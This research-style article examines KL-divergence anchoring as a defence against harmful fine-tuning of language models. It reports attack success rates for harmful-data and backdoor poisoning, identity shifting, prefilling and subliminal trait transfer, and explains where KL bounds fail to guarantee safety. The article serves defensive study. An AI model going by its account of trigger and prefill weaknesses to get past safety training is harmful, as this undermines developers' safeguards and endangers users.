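The optimum of this loss explains the sharp contrast. According to the paper's appendix, the code computes the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. If both terms are averaged over tokens in the same way, the loss is lowest when the model's next-token distribution is 1 − β times the training data's distribution plus β times the reference model's. At β = 0.9, the model would open with a refusal about 90% as often as the reference does, and at β = 0.1, only about 10% as often. If the software nearly always picks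 the most probable token, the β = 0.9 model refuses and the β = 0.1 model complies. But someone who could sample freely from the β = 0.9 model would get a harmful opening about once in ten tries.

The same average shows how the fine-tuned model inherits shallow safety from the reference model. The harmful answers in the training data never switch to a refusal partway through, so at any point in them, the fine-tuned model's chance of switching is at most β times the reference model's.

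An adaptive coefficient should help most when a dataset mixes safe and harmful examples. When harmful examples made up 1% to 9% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) was 63% to 95% without a constraint, 3% to 12% with Qi and colleagues' loss, and 1% to 9% with adaptive KL. Scores for ordinary helpfulness were similar for all three. After backdoor poisoning, the trigger worked 42% to 46% of the time on three of the five models with Qi and colleagues' loss, and 7% to 18% of the time with adaptive KL. These comparisons don't include a fixed KL weight of 0.9, so they can't separate the benefit of adapting β from that of an ordinary KL penalty.

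The type of penalty may matter. On Qwen2.5-3B, the older loss protected the model much less well at high learning rates, while the adaptive method remained effective across a thousandfold range of rates. A KL penalty can pull the model back after an oversized step, which the older loss can't do.

Adaptive KL did less well against identity shifting, where the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3.4% to 16.0%, compared with 22.8% without any constraint. The examples in that attack contain no explicitly harmful answers, so a critic that screens for harmful requests may rate them as safe and weaken the KL constraint.

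### What else the anchor holds in place

A KL penalty discourages all changes from the reference model, including improvements. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on mathematics or programming and measured the effect on refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and other behaviour. For two 3-billion-parameter models, they added a KL penalty towards the starting model and varied its coefficient, β. Without the penalty, the measures changed by an average of 4.68 percentage points, counting both increases and decreases. The average change fell to 4.26 points at β = 0.05, 3.80 at 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5.

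At β = 0.5, the number of measures that had clearly moved by more than five points fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. Another 46 stayed within five points, and the remaining 53 were too uncertain to classify. Elcock and colleagues note that the penalty also reversed improvements. If a safe model refuses too many harmless questions, a strong anchor would preserve that too.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO preserved behaviour better than supervised fine-tuning with the KL penalty. Across four models, GRPO shifted the measures by an average of 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for supervised fine-tuning without the penalty. Elcock and colleagues describe their GRPO training as also anchored by KL, and it learns from the model's own replies rather than from written examples, so either feature could explain the difference.

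A narrower anchor might avoid some of the drawbacks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied models that pick up a hidden trait from seemingly unrelated data. They gave a teacher model a system prompt that made it malicious, had it write number sequences, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student then gave malicious answers to other questions 29.55% of the time.

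Liu and colleagues' defence tracks the student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers and combines them into one measure of movement towards the trait. Movement within a set range is not penalised, and beyond it the penalty grows with the square of the excess. This reduced malicious answers to 6.45% and slightly lowered accuracy on the number task. However, the developer has to know which trait to look for. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier method that suppressed selected internal features, after which the bad behaviour eventually returned, apparently by other routes.

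### What a small KL divergence guarantees

A small measured KL does put a limit on how much more harmful a model can have become. Score the harm of each reply from 0 to 1, and let H be the expected harm. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\big|H_\theta-H_{\mathrm{ref}}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

A KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to ten percentage points. If the reference model gives harmful replies 1.5% of the time, an exact calculation for two outcomes gives a tighter limit of about 4.5% on the new rate.

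The bound quickly becomes useless as the KL grows. It applies to the KL over a whole reply, so a difference of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens. At 2 nats, the bound allows a change of up to 1, which is the largest possible.

It also applies only to the prompts used to measure the KL, and only on average. Qi and colleagues' six-step attack raised the overall rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Changing the chance of a harmful reply to a single request by that much requires a KL of at least 3.3 nats, so an average KL of 0.02 nats would still allow it on about one prompt in 170.

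A model can behave quite differently on prompts outside the set it was measured on. After unconstrained backdoor training, Qi and colleagues' Llama model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% of those with it. A test using only harmful requests without the trigger would have missed most of the damage. Similarly, measuring KL on number prompts puts no limit on how the student trained on number sequences answers other questions.

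A change in context has the same effect. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model with safety instructions in the system prompt, then removed them for testing. A KL measured with those instructions in place would not establish how the model behaves without them. They also tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the weights were identical. Even a model that matches its reference perfectly is only as safe as the reference is in the setting where people use it.

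Prefilling also changes the context. Suppose a fine-tuned model begins harmfully once in 1,000 replies, and its continuations after such an opening differ from the reference's by 3 nats. Those continuations add only 0.003 nats to the total KL. If the models otherwise match, the bound limits the change in ordinary harm to about four percentage points. When an attacker supplies the opening, the full 3 nats apply, and the bound no longer limits the change. To draw any conclusion about safety depth from KL, a researcher would have to measure it after harmful openings, with a reference that recovers from them.

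### When the reference is unsafe

*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) describes AWARE, a fine-tuning method that does not rely on a safe reference model. AWARE samples several replies to each prompt, and another language model scores them for safety. The method gives safety more weight when the scores are low or inconsistent, and trains the model to decline when all the replies are bad. It can therefore correct a model that was unsafe from the start, whereas anchoring to that same model would work against the correction.

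They contrast it with DPO-C, which they describe as a variant of DPO from Qi and colleagues that needs an already aligned reference. This seems to be the loss with a separate β at each token. If so, the label is a little misleading, because that loss borrows its derivation from DPO but has no rejected replies. It constrains how far the probability of each token in the fine-tuning examples can rise above its value under the initial safe model.

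Developers sometimes have a good reason to anchor to an unsafe model. Latif and colleagues wanted to make a reasoning model safer without losing its mathematical ability, so their method pulls the weights back towards the original model after each update. This preserves the mathematical ability, but any safety improvement has to come from the reward.

### Who applies the penalty

All these anchors work only if the person running the training chooses to use them. A company that adapts a model to its own documents has good reason to do so. The main drawbacks are some lost task performance and the extra memory needed for the reference model. Goel and colleagues found that Qi and colleagues' loss doubled peak memory use. By storing the reference model's outputs in advance, Goel and colleagues reduced their own method's peak memory use to between 1.05 and 1.25 times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

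A provider that fine-tunes models for customers can also enforce an anchor, because customers supply the data but don't choose the loss. Qi and colleagues recommend their constraint for this use. The customer may be hostile, so the provider has to worry about data that look harmless and about triggers that its tests won't contain.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out, so the relevant figure for that attacker is the 88.9% ASR after unconstrained training. Only safety that the earlier training built into the weights could slow such an attack.
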